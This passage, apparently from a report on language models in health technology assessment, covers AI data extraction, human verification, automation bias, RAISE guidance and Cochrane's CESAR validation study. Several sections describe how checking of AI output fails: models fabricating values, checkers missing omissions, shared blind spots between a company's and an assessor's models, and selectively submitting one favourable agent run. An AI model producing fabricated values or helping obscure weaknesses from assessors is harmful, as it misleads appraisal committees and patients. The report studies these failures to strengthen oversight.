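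The reply is right about where the problem came from, but it leaves out that a widely used model makes the same choices repeatedly. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's main analysis usually entered two measures of immigration together, which none of the 342 human analyses did. Codex's analyses resembled each other much more than the human ones did, with a median similarity of 0.70 against about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. When teams of people make different unstated choices, they disagree, and the disagreement prompts questions. If a company and its external assessment group use the same language model, they may both extend the survival curves for life, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

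### Asking the model to list its assumptions

A more practical reply is that a language model will list its assumptions on request and reprogram the analysis under different ones, which a tired economist may not do. NICE counts this among the possible benefits of generative AI. In the survival example, the list might include "the relative benefit continues for life", and a reader could then ask for a version in which the benefit stops.

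A model's list of its own judgment calls can be wrong because it depends on the model describing its work correctly. Claude, for example, once described a line of discounting code as half-cycle correction. Such a list also tends to cover only the kinds of choice that somebody expected. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items from AI analyses did not fit a fixed set of categories. A template with fields for time horizon, discounting and duration of benefit would reveal the large choices in an economic model but could miss the tie-breaking rule that determined which relapse counted as a patient's first.

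A log of everything the agent did is more reliable than the agent's summary, and software can record it automatically. Few human analysts keep such a complete record. Miao and colleagues use these logs to calculate an m-value, the probability that a sound analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value suggests that the result is unusual among the alternatives. Producing the alternative analyses for the immigration question cost about $100, which an assessment group could afford if it had the data. The m-value still depends on which analyses the agents try, although two different agents agreed on 93% of the results flagged as extreme.

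Rerunning an analysis can also show that its unstated choices have little effect on the result. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in the gaps. Their estimates clustered around the team's original one. If rerunning the analysis in a company's submission gave widely scattered estimates, that would point assessors to the choices that need explaining.

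*Inference after coding agents* proposes to detect selection by replaying the agent on random parts of the dataset and measuring how readily it reports an analysis that happens to look favourable. This can correct for the agent's own selectivity, but not for that of a person who runs the agent 20 times, keeps the run with the lowest cost-effectiveness ratio and submits a complete and accurate log of only that run.

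## What human checking catches and misses

Almost everyone who proposes using language models to draft evidence syntheses adds that a person will check the output, which they call keeping a human in the loop. They reason that a reviewer will compare the draft with its sources and catch any mistakes the model makes before the draft reaches the committee.

That conclusion assumes that the error is visible in the material the checker looks at, that the checker has time to look for it and knows enough to recognise it, and that the checker judges independently instead of going along with the draft. A check can fail if any one of these assumptions is wrong. In the colitis review, a skilled and unhurried checker may still pass a table that lacks the week 52 remission rate, because nothing in the table shows that it is missing.

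### Six reviews in which people checked Claude's work

The best evidence on combining model extraction with human checking comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). This study within reviews tested the method inside six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects from hospital infections to support for bereaved people. In each review, one team extracted the data using people only, while another had a person verify a first extraction by Claude. Adjudicators compared the two versions without knowing which team had produced which. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

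*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a 2025 presentation by the lead author, Gartlehner, breaks the results down by type of error and by time.

| | Claude's draft, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
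| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

In this study, a major error was one that significantly compromised the accuracy of the data and could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The teams using Claude were slightly more accurate overall and took a third less time, so replacing one person with the model did no visible harm.

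A rate of 2.5% still means that about 234 major errors, or nearly four per study, remained after a person had checked the data. The human-only teams left about as many. The checkers also missed some fabricated values.

Gartlehner and colleagues warn that deciding whether two extractions agreed, and how serious an error was, required subjective judgement, and that tracking time consistently was hard. The adjudicators went back to the articles when the two versions disagreed, so a mistake that both teams made would probably have counted as correct. If the teams' errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 1% of items (0.09 × 0.11). The true figure may be higher, because both teams could overlook the same detail, such as a footnote.

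The results also describe the data after verification, so they do not show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught. It is therefore unclear how much of the final accuracy came from the checking and how much from the draft. The versions of Claude used (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) are long out of date. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but checkers may be more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

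The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The version published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concludes that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only work. This more modest conclusion fits the data better.

### Newer trials

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial in which four physicians and a pharmacist in Japan worked through articles on mpox, a viral infection. They received a summary by OpenAI's o3 for some articles and only the PDF for others. After adjustment for differences between people and papers, the summaries saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per article. But with only 20 completed tasks, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes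 to a saving of 17.3, so the trial does not establish that the summaries save time.

Accuracy was 100% with and without the model, but this result gives an appraisal body little information about missing data. The first author alone judged whether each summary conveyed the article's meaning, not whether particular figures were right or complete. The software also gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each article. The articles averaged 3,365 words, roughly 20,000 characters or more, so the model saw at most about half of a typical one.

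*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a larger comparison, which will test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children, with about 4,400 independent data items. One pair of people will extract and verify the data by hand. In the other pair, one person will prompt Claude and the other will verify the result. The researchers will also ask Claude to find its own mistakes. They plan to check accuracy only where the two versions disagree, so they will not count errors that appear in both versions either.

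### Why omissions get through

Someone who checks a finished draft compares each number in its table with the source article. This can catch wrong numbers but not missing rows. To notice a missing row, the checker has to read the article without relying on the draft and list what should be there, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract results for 12 subgroups of a lung cancer trial in one go. Eight of the rows contained at least one error, and two were missing. A person checking the table line by line would have had a chance to correct the eight faulty rows, but nothing in the table would have alerted them to the two missing ones.

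Software makers have concentrated on making the items that appear in a draft quicker to check. Elicit, which sells a tool for systematic reviews, links each extracted value to the passage or table it came from. *GUEST* (2026) likewise recommends prompting tools for a quotation or page reference with every value, because extraction errors can corrupt a meta-analysis and are hard to detect later. These references help reviewers catch fabrication and many misattributions, but they don't reveal items the model left out.

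Such links may even narrow what the checker reads. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, suggests that a reviewer may favour the passages a model has highlighted over the rest of the article. She also warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have considered all the information when they have seen only what the software showed them. A careful reviewer also reads the supplementary files, the trial registration and earlier versions of the paper. If the colitis trial's week 52 results are in an online appendix and the model received only the main PDF, the draft can omit the most important number even if every number it includes is correct.

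The results from the six reviews fit this account. Missed data made up about three fifths of the errors that remained after a person verified Claude's work. It was also the largest category of error for the human-only teams, so the weakness is not new, and verification did not remove it.

The same applies to screening if the checker reads only the records a model kept. It also applies to judgment calls, as when human experts passed most of the immigration analyses without seeing the ones the agents had discarded.

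### Deferring to the machine

People may accept even an obvious error because a machine proposed it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Overlooking a trial that the draft does not mention is an error of omission in this sense.

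The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

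Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, as it did for 223 healthcare professionals in a simulated diagnosis study cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. According to the review, juniors and non-specialists accept wrong output more often, and people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Showing the machine's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

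These figures probably overstate the danger for simple data extraction, because a reviewer can open the article and find the number, whereas a radiologist cannot look up the right rating of a mammogram. Macnamara notes that nobody has tested automation bias in data extraction. But the link between deference and difficulty suggests that checkers will be more likely to accept the draft's answer on judgments than on facts. A checker can verify a patient count in seconds. The article gives no answer to check against for a risk-of-bias rating or the choice of how long a treatment's benefit lasts, and trained people often disagree about such ratings.

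Giving the checker formal responsibility may not reduce over-reliance on the model. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decision. She proposes an experiment to test whether the model's role matters, in which skilled reviewers would work either without a model or with one as their assistant, an independent second extractor or a judge. She expects people to defer least to an assistant. She notes that reviewers may also reject correct output because a machine produced it, so the experiment would need to count good suggestions rejected as well as bad ones accepted.

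### Checking a draft or working separately

Instead of checking the model's draft, a person can extract the data without seeing it, and someone can then compare the two versions. The advantage is largest for omissions. Suppose a trial report contains 100 items that the colitis review needs, and a model leaves out ten. If a person checks the draft and notices two of the gaps, eight items stay missing. If the person instead works separately and also leaves out ten, and the two sets of omissions are unrelated, only about one item is missing from both versions. The comparison reveals the other 18 omissions, because each of those items appears in one version. If both leave out five of the same items, those five stay missing.

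Human reviewers make modestly fewer errors when two of them extract data separately than when one checks the other's work. Gartlehner collected error rates from several studies, which were 34% to 36% for one person extracting alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted independently. The studies also differed in other ways, so the small gap between the last two ranges is uncertain. In addition, they involved people checking other people's work, and reviewers may trust a colleague more or less than they trust software.

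Two studies of data extraction support pairing one person with one model. In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025), the tool was 81.4% accurate on 602 data points and the human reviewer 86.7%. Wherever the two agreed, the answer was right, but that result may be inflated because the researchers judged accuracy against a consensus. If the people who set the consensus reopened only the disputed items, every agreed answer would count as right. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found seven invented values, 4% of the data that two AI tools extracted. They propose that a tool do the second extraction and that the second person compare it with the first person's. An invented value would then usually show up as a disagreement.

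Some teams consult the model only after people have finished the work. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two reviewers extracted the data independently and then cross-checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a similar process for a dataset of research results, in which GPT-4 flagged possible errors in the human work and a person settled each one. Models used this way can find what people miss. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that language models flagged studies the research team had wrongly excluded. But people still do all the work they did before, so this arrangement improves accuracy without saving time, and a company that adopted a model to meet a deadline has little reason to choose it.

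The two versions can also become less independent while remaining formally separate. Reviewers usually adjust a prompt after comparing the model's answers with their own. Macnamara warns that repeated adjustment may lead the model to agree with the reviewer, which would make its agreement less useful as a check.

Several newer systems reduce how much people check. *EviSearch* (2026) sends a person only the cells of a data table on which its AI agents disagree. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* describes flagging results in which the system has low or medium confidence, typically no more than 10% of the data. Checking only the flagged items makes sense if they contain most of the errors. However, models can make the same errors, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly did on the knee-surgery studies, and comparing their answers then flags very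 few of those errors.

### When the assessor uses a model too

The external assessment group's critique is another check on a company's submission. It is most useful when the group approaches the evidence differently from the company, so it could become less useful if the company drafts with a language model and the group uses a similar one to critique the draft.

A model can already produce a respectable critique. In *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-5.4 critique a company's submission to NICE for the lung cancer drug lorlatinib. They chose an appraisal that came out after the model's training data ended. The model found 12 of the 14 key issues that the real external assessment group (EAG) had raised, including immature survival data and a weak indirect comparison. It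 raised 19 issues in all, of which three were false alarms, and invented no trials or values. A first draft took less than two hours.

That is attractive to an assessment group with a few weeks to read a submission. But a consultancy tested its own system, on only one appraisal. To prevent fabrication, the researchers let the model take facts only from the section of the submission it was critiquing. A model restricted this way can notice that an indirect comparison is weak, but it can't find evidence outside that section, such as a head-to-head trial the company missed.

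Weaknesses would be more likely to go unnoticed if the company's model and the assessor's model had the same blind spots. If each model overlooks two issues in 14, both overlook about 2% of issues when their oversights are unrelated, and 14% when they overlook the same ones. The abstract's title mentions anticipating critique, and a company could run such a tool before submitting. The company would then either fix the weaknesses the tool found, which would benefit everyone, or word the submission to obscure them. In either case, an assessor who ran a similar tool would get a cleaner report than the submission deserved.

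Using a model from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though the example of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that much of it may remain. It helps more to start part of the critique independently of the submission, for example by having an assessor repeat a search or read the main trials before opening the company's tables. That would change NICE's usual practice for a single medicine.

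At least one external assessment group has examined AI-assisted systematic literature reviews (SLRs) in a live appraisal. According to *Can AI-Assisted SLRs Meet HTA Standards?* (2026), the group judged the methods of two such reviews appropriate and the AI-assisted selection of studies in line with accepted practice, but asked for more transparency about data extraction and critical appraisal. NICE raised no concerns about the reviews' methods in its final draft guidance. This shows that assessors will accept the approach, but approving a method does not necessarily involve looking for the studies it missed.

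### NICE's mock appraisal

In October 2025 NICE suggested testing AI in a mock appraisal run alongside a standard one. It listed three options: an AI-assisted submission followed by a normal human critique, a normal submission followed by an AI-assisted critique, or generative AI in an economic model that NICE builds itself. None of these would test an AI-assisted submission followed by an AI-assisted critique, where the AI could miss the same errors in both.

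NICE has since turned the idea into two pilots. One is the company's AI-assisted version of a past submission. In the other, an external assessment group will review an AI-assisted submission by its standard methods, looking at reproducibility, validation, error detection and how much human involvement is needed. NICE expects the project to produce a checklist for transparent use of AI. It had published no results by early December 2026.

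The pilots will not show whether assessors notice a trial that a model failed to find, because the company may use AI to design, build, check and document its economic model but not for the systematic review. NICE's description also does not mention planting known errors, and without them the group cannot count the errors it misses.

Caution about assessors using AI is common. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment* (2026) reports that project participants saw promise in using it to prepare dossiers but did not think it was ready for routine use in judging evidence. Assessors may adopt it anyway as submissions are written faster and take longer to read.

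### The hours spent checking

When a model does the drafting, checking takes most of the remaining time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds to extract data from each study. With human review, extraction took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than by hand. A faster model would save almost no time, so the only way to save much more is to check less.

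The time saved also varies. In Gartlehner's breakdown of the six reviews, the median time per study fell from 113 to 45 minutes in a review of tobacco use among young people, but rose from 60 to 85 minutes in a review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery. At the overall median saving of 41 minutes per study, the colitis review, with 40 trials, would take about 27 fewer hours, or less than four working days. That helps near a deadline but is small compared with the 67 weeks an average review takes.

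Whether 84 minutes is enough for a proper check depends on how much there is to check. The review of counselling to prevent heart disease had 3,265 data items from seven studies, about 466 per study. The AI-assisted team spent a median of 106 minutes per study, or roughly 14 seconds per item, including the time needed to run the model. This pace is not absurd, because many items sit side by side in a table, but it leaves little time to look for omissions.

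Elicit states that searching the sources for every data point takes up much of the time that AI saves, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because its links are meant to solve this problem.

Hardly anyone records how long people spend supervising language models used for economic modelling. NICE did not record this time in its three experiments, and recommends that future tests do so. It also strongly recommends line-by-line quality control of code written by language models, as for code written by people. Nearly all the companies' economic models in NICE's 2017 appraisals contained errors despite the usual checks.

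### Who will be able to check

Human checking also assumes that the checker is competent, and today many are. Most people who verify a language model's work in 2026 learned to extract data and program economic models by doing it themselves. A reviewer who has entered hundreds of results by hand knows that a figure after a ± sign may be a standard error, and that a remission rate of 80% on placebo is probably in the wrong column.

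Health economists, data scientists and others who attended NICE's workshops in 2025 worried that junior economists would lose this training if generative AI took over the basic modelling tasks. Macnamara raises a related concern for reviewers, that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they are not using it, leaving them less able to notice its mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, which gives some reason to take this concern seriously.

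None of this measures skill loss among reviewers or health economists. A direct test would compare junior staff who had spent a year verifying drafts with others who had spent it extracting data by hand. Both groups would extract data from the same trial reports without a model and check the same drafts for planted errors.

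## Validation and the question of how good is good enough

Besides checking every value a tool produces, reviewers can measure how often it makes errors and decide whether that rate is acceptable, but few have had good figures for this. In a 2022 survey of 253 systematic reviewers, technology assessors and guideline developers, 89% had used an automation tool, but users often abandoned the tools they tried. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) report in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that the biggest obstacle in that survey was reviewers not knowing how well a given tool performed, rather than poor accuracy.

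### Validation and verification

Suppose the company with the colitis injection buys software that uses a language model to extract trial data. Evidence that the software works could come from three activities, which people often confuse.

- **Validating the tool in general.** Someone runs the software on reviews whose answers are already known and reports its sensitivity and error rate. The result may not carry over to the colitis trials. One automated extraction system scored 96% on psoriasis trials and 60% on insomnia trials.
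- **Validating the tool within the review.** The company's reviewers extract data from a sample of the colitis trials without seeing the software's answers, then compare the two versions and count the errors.
- **Verifying the output.** A person compares each value in the software's draft with the article and corrects the mistakes.

Verification corrects the errors that a checker notices but does not estimate how many remain. Validation within the review provides that estimate, and it counts omissions because the reviewers list what each article contains before seeing the draft. However, it does not correct the errors in the rest of the trials.

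Validating the software on a sample and verifying all of its output also take different amounts of time. At the median times from Gartlehner's six reviews, 40 colitis trials would take roughly 83 hours to extract by hand or 56 hours to verify from a model's draft. If the company extracted 12 trials by hand as a test and then accepted the software's output for the other 28, it would spend about 25 hours. Validation saves the most time when people stop checking afterwards, but a test that overstates the software's accuracy also does the most harm in that case.

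### RAISE and its five-part check

The most widely backed guidance on these choices is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis, or RAISE. According to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, people from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and a network of automation researchers began it, and more than 30 others joined later. The group surveyed the field, posted a first version in September 2024 and split it into three papers in 2025. RAISE 1 covers who should do what, RAISE 2 how to build and evaluate tools, and RAISE 3 how to select and use them. Cochrane (2026) dates version 4 to early March 2026.

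Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews or set standards for them, issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the result.

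RAISE 3 contains a five-part check for reviewers to carry out before they adopt a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe the parts in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*. Lenkewitz works at IQWiG, so the German appraisal body has contributed to the guidance.

1. **Purpose.** Reviewers establish whether the tool's intended use matches their task, whether people will have enough oversight, and whether the developer records the model version and prompts.
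2. **Data.** They look for the sources of the training and test data, for gaps such as English-only articles, and for a clear separation between the two sets.
3. **Performance.** They look for a published validation detailed enough to repeat, judge whether it meets their own threshold, and consider whether performance could change over time.
4. **Usability.** They weigh the cost, the training and support on offer, and their own team's skills.
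5. **Transparency and licences.** They read the terms of use, find out whether the developer trains models on uploaded files, and look for conflicts of interest.

The reviewers then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations, or not proceed. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists grounds for not proceeding, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, claims supported only by the developer's own studies, and terms that let the developer train on uploaded content with no way to opt out. The check relies on public information, which is often limited, though some developers published more after Cochrane contacted them.

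Every tool that uses a language model currently gets "proceed with mitigations", because its inner workings are poorly understood. Reviewers must therefore verify its outputs or validate it through a study within their own review. A company could meet this requirement through verification alone, even though people who verify a draft tend to miss what it leaves out.

### Five levels of acceptable use

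RAISE 3 also grades uses of AI at each stage of a review on five levels. The definitions and most of the examples below come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software. The company warns that the guide is its own interpretation, and it has an interest in a permissive one. The examples for human verification come from Flemyng and Lenkewitz.

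| Level | What reviewers may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations | Rule-based meta-analysis software |
| Human verification required | Use the output after people have checked it, usually by reading and amending all of it | Formulating the question, drafting text, translating a search for another database |
| Validation within the review required | Use the output without a full check only if a test in this review finds it adequate | Screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias ratings |
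| Exploratory and supplementary | Use the output as a starting point or as an addition to the usual methods | Searching for studies |
| Not acceptable | Do not rely on the output | A language model combining results across studies |

Most of the work that language models do in a submission falls under validation within the review, but some of the boundaries are unclear. Flemyng and Lenkewitz put text drafting under human verification, while Nested Knowledge treats general text generation as exploratory. This matters to a company that wants a model to write its results section, because exploratory output needs extensive rewriting, not just a check.

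The ban on combining results still allows a language model to write the code for a network meta-analysis, if the reviewers document it and know enough statistics to review it. The model may not read ten trial reports and state what they show together, because a synthesis also requires someone to judge whether the trials belong together and to test how robust the result is. RAISE covers evidence synthesis, so it sets no level for a company building an economic model.

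### Cochrane's CESAR study

A tool's performance in one review is weak evidence of how it will perform in the next, and general validations have mostly been small and scattered. The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR) aims to improve on them. Its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), uses a design from drug research called the adaptive platform trial, in which researchers test several treatments against one shared control group, drop those that perform badly and add new ones without starting again.

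CESAR applies this to about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Review teams screen titles and abstracts, screen full texts and extract data by the conventional method, in which two trained people work independently. AI tools do the same tasks, both with human help and fully automatically. The researchers allocate the tools at random and measure accuracy, time and ease of use. To test stability, they run each automated task ten times within a day.

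Cochrane received 48 proposals and shortlisted nine tools, including otto-SR, whose developers report better-than-human results. Gartlehner reports in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that Cochrane's AI methods group ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest. Five others are in reserve.

The researchers set stopping rules for the interim analyses in advance. They drop a tool from the study if it crosses either limit in any row of this table. The table omits a separate limit for usability.

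| Measure | Minimum: stop if the measured figure is | Aim: stop if even the optimistic end of its 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening, share of ineligible articles correctly rejected | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Items with a major error | above 3% | above 2% |

CESAR defines a major error in nearly the same words as Gartlehner's earlier study within six reviews.

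In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner leads the study, lists 30 November 2026 as the project's end date, so the results are due about now.

### What the confidence interval does in the rule

Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible studies. Its sensitivity is 90%, above the minimum of 80%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The tool is kept because its true sensitivity could still exceed 95%. If it finds 180 of 200, its sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The tool is then rejected because the whole interval is below 95%.

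A tool can thus survive because the researchers have too little data to rule it out. Drug trials that aim to show a new drug is no worse than an old one use a stricter test, which requires the pessimistic end of the interval to stay within the allowed margin. The tool that found 18 of 20 studies would fail that test badly. CESAR's rule suits its purpose of dropping weak tools early, but a vendor could not treat survival as proof of 95% sensitivity. Gartlehner's presentation describes the statistical analysis as exploratory and descriptive.

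The published rule is ambiguous for major errors. Flemyng's table applies the upper limit of the interval to every measure, but for errors the lower limit is the optimistic one. Read literally, the rule would remove a tool that made four major errors in 400 items, because its interval reaches about 2.5% even though its error rate is only 1%. Flemyng's explanation that a tool is removed when "even the most optimistic estimate" falls short implies that the researchers mean the lower limit.

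The choice of limits also matters. The human-only teams in the earlier study within six reviews made major errors in 2.7% of 9,341 items. If those items were independent, the interval would run from 2.4% to 3.0%. Its lower end would be above 2%, so CESAR would have stopped the human teams under the limits that Flemyng gives. Gartlehner's presentation gives slightly different extraction limits, with a major-error aim of 2.5% and sensitivities of 90% and 98%. Under that aim, the teams could have continued.

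### Where the numbers come from

The sensitivity limits come largely from opinion. In June 2025 Cochrane asked people interested in evidence synthesis and AI how accurate a review should be. For each measure, the CESAR team set its minimum at the 25th percentile of the answers and its target at the 75th. The minimum sensitivity for screening was 80%, so a quarter of the respondents would have accepted that or less.

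Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports that only 92 people replied and that some were unsure what terms such as precision and recall meant. Some of their expectations also exceed what people achieve. The summary expectation for risk-of-bias ratings was 90%, although trained reviewers using RoB 2 agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

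Human performance gives a better sense of scale for screening. According to the joint position statement, one person screening abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, or a sensitivity of 87%. In the gaze review, individual screeners found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies, and two independent workflows together found 98%. CESAR's minimum of 80% is therefore close to the performance of one person working alone, and its target of 95% is close to that of the two-person screening expected in a submission. A tool that replaces both reviewers should meet the 95% target, but one that works alongside a person can be useful at a lower sensitivity, provided the two miss different studies.

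Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for what counts as good enough, and recommends that reviewers who set their own thresholds do so before they see the results. Appraisal bodies offer no numerical thresholds.

### How many items to check

Suppose the company wants to show that its software makes major errors in fewer than 2% of items. Its reviewers independently extract 150 items from the colitis trials, compare them with the software's answers and find no major errors. That does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of 150 clean items in a row would be:

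0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.048, or about 5%

A true rate of about 2% is therefore just compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level. For any number of items n with no errors, the highest compatible rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

With 100 clean items, the upper limit on the rate of major errors is about 3%, and with 300 it is about 1%. To keep the limit under 2%, the company would need about 150 items with no major errors, 240 with one, or 315 with two. Even if the software's true rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in 150 items is only 22%, so a company that plans for exactly 150 will probably have to extend the test.

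These sums assume that the items are independent, and items from the same article are not. If the software overlooks a footnote, every value in that table may be wrong. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per article − 1) × correlation within articles

The correlation is 0 if errors are scattered at random and 1 if each article is entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose it is 0.05 and the reviewers take 30 items from each of five trials. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 150 items carry as much information as about 61 independent ones. If the reviewers found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. To bring that limit back down to 2%, they would need about 370 items from 12 or 13 trials. If they took only five items from each trial, the design effect would be 1.2, and 180 items from 36 trials would be enough.

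Few reviews include that many trials, and opening another article takes time. The correlation is also a guess until someone measures it for the software in question.

Screening is harder to validate, because only the relevant studies count towards sensitivity. Suppose the colitis search returns 4,000 records, 40 of them relevant, and the reviewers screen a random 10% themselves. The sample will contain about four relevant studies, and even if the software finds all four, its true sensitivity could be as low as 47%. If the reviewers screened all 4,000 records and the software missed nothing, the 40 studies would support a claim of only about 93% sensitivity. A claim of 95% requires 59 relevant studies with no misses.

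A company therefore can't prove 95% sensitivity from a typical submission alone. It would have to combine its own test with results from other reviews on similar questions, which shared studies such as CESAR should help provide. But CESAR is also limited by small numbers, since an update may add only a few eligible studies.

### When the model changes

Validation results go out of date. A vendor may replace the underlying language model without telling its customers, and a newer model is not always better. In NICE's first experiment, the rebuilt economic model deviated further from the original after an upgrade from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. *Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR* warns that updates may force a team to re-evaluate a tool mid-project.

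Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that conventional evaluations may be outdated before anyone uses them. Platform studies partly address this problem because researchers can drop an old tool and add a new one under the same protocol. But even a platform study takes months. CESAR's ten runs within a day measure random variation, but they would not detect a change of model in the following quarter.

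A company can protect its review with less work by rerunning the software on the hand-extracted sample whenever the model or prompt changes, which takes a few minutes plus some time to compare the results. The reviewers must keep that sample separate from the articles they use to improve the prompt. If they reword the prompt until the errors in the sample disappear, the sample no longer measures how the software will do on the other trials, and the 3 ÷ n rule stops applying. RAISE 2 therefore requires separate data for developing and evaluating prompts.

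### Test papers that the model may have seen

A language model may have been trained on the published review used to grade its output. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate the problem with two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one whose honest score of 68% is a better guide to what that student knows.

The risk that a model has memorised the answers weakens tests on old published reviews far more than tests within a new one. In a new review, the company's reviewers create their own unpublished answers, so the model cannot have memorised them. Testing inside live review updates gives CESAR some of the same protection. Researchers who use published reviews can choose ones that appeared after the model's training data ended, as happened in a test of 515 screening prompts.

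A model may remember articles on the older comparator trials from its training data, but a company's newest trials will not be there. A validation sample consisting mainly of old trials can therefore overstate performance on the trials that matter most to the appraisal, so the sample should include some of the newest.

### Who runs the tests

Developers carry out many of the published evaluations and choose which reviews to test on. The joint position statement recommends considering evaluations by independent methodologists when they exist. Nested Knowledge cites an independent conference evaluation from 2025 in which its software found more than 90% of the relevant studies and saved about 85% of the time. Finding that share of studies is comfortably above CESAR's minimum for screening but may fall short of its target.

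Evaluations can be more or less independent of the companies whose tools they test. Gartlehner is affiliated with RTI International, an American research institute that has held shares in Nested Knowledge since 2024. Gartlehner discloses this and reports no personal relationship with either company whose tool CESAR is testing. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund the study, and the team published its stopping rules before the results, which makes it harder to favour one tool later.

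### Mistakes in the human answers

Validation compares software's output with a reference made by people, which can itself contain errors. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite methodological studies that found errors, most of them minor, in about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews. If a reference of 150 items had that error rate, software that made no mistakes would appear to get about 22 wrong.

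Reviewers can fix much of this by checking the article whenever the two versions disagree, but they will still miss errors that the reviewer and the software share. A second person can estimate how common these shared errors are by re-extracting a small random sample of the agreed items.

### Errors that change the answer

Thresholds such as 95% and 2% give every study and every item equal weight, but losing the colitis review's only head-to-head trial would matter far more than losing one of its placebo trials. Respondents to Cochrane's survey accepted AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions. Gartlehner says that nobody has yet quantified this risk and that CESAR will be the first attempt, by tracing how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings.

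Those results will be a better basis for thresholds than percentiles of opinion, but they will not cover the effect of errors on the economic model, where a 10% error in one drug's cost can raise the cost-effectiveness ratio by a third. A company could measure that effect itself, because it already has both the software's values and the corrected human ones for the trials in its validation sample. It can run the meta-analysis and the economic model with each set and report how far the ratio moves. A shift from £28,000 to £28,300 per QALY would reassure a committee more than an accuracy of 97%, provided that the sample included the trials on which the ratio depends.

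## What appraisal bodies require, and what companies disclose

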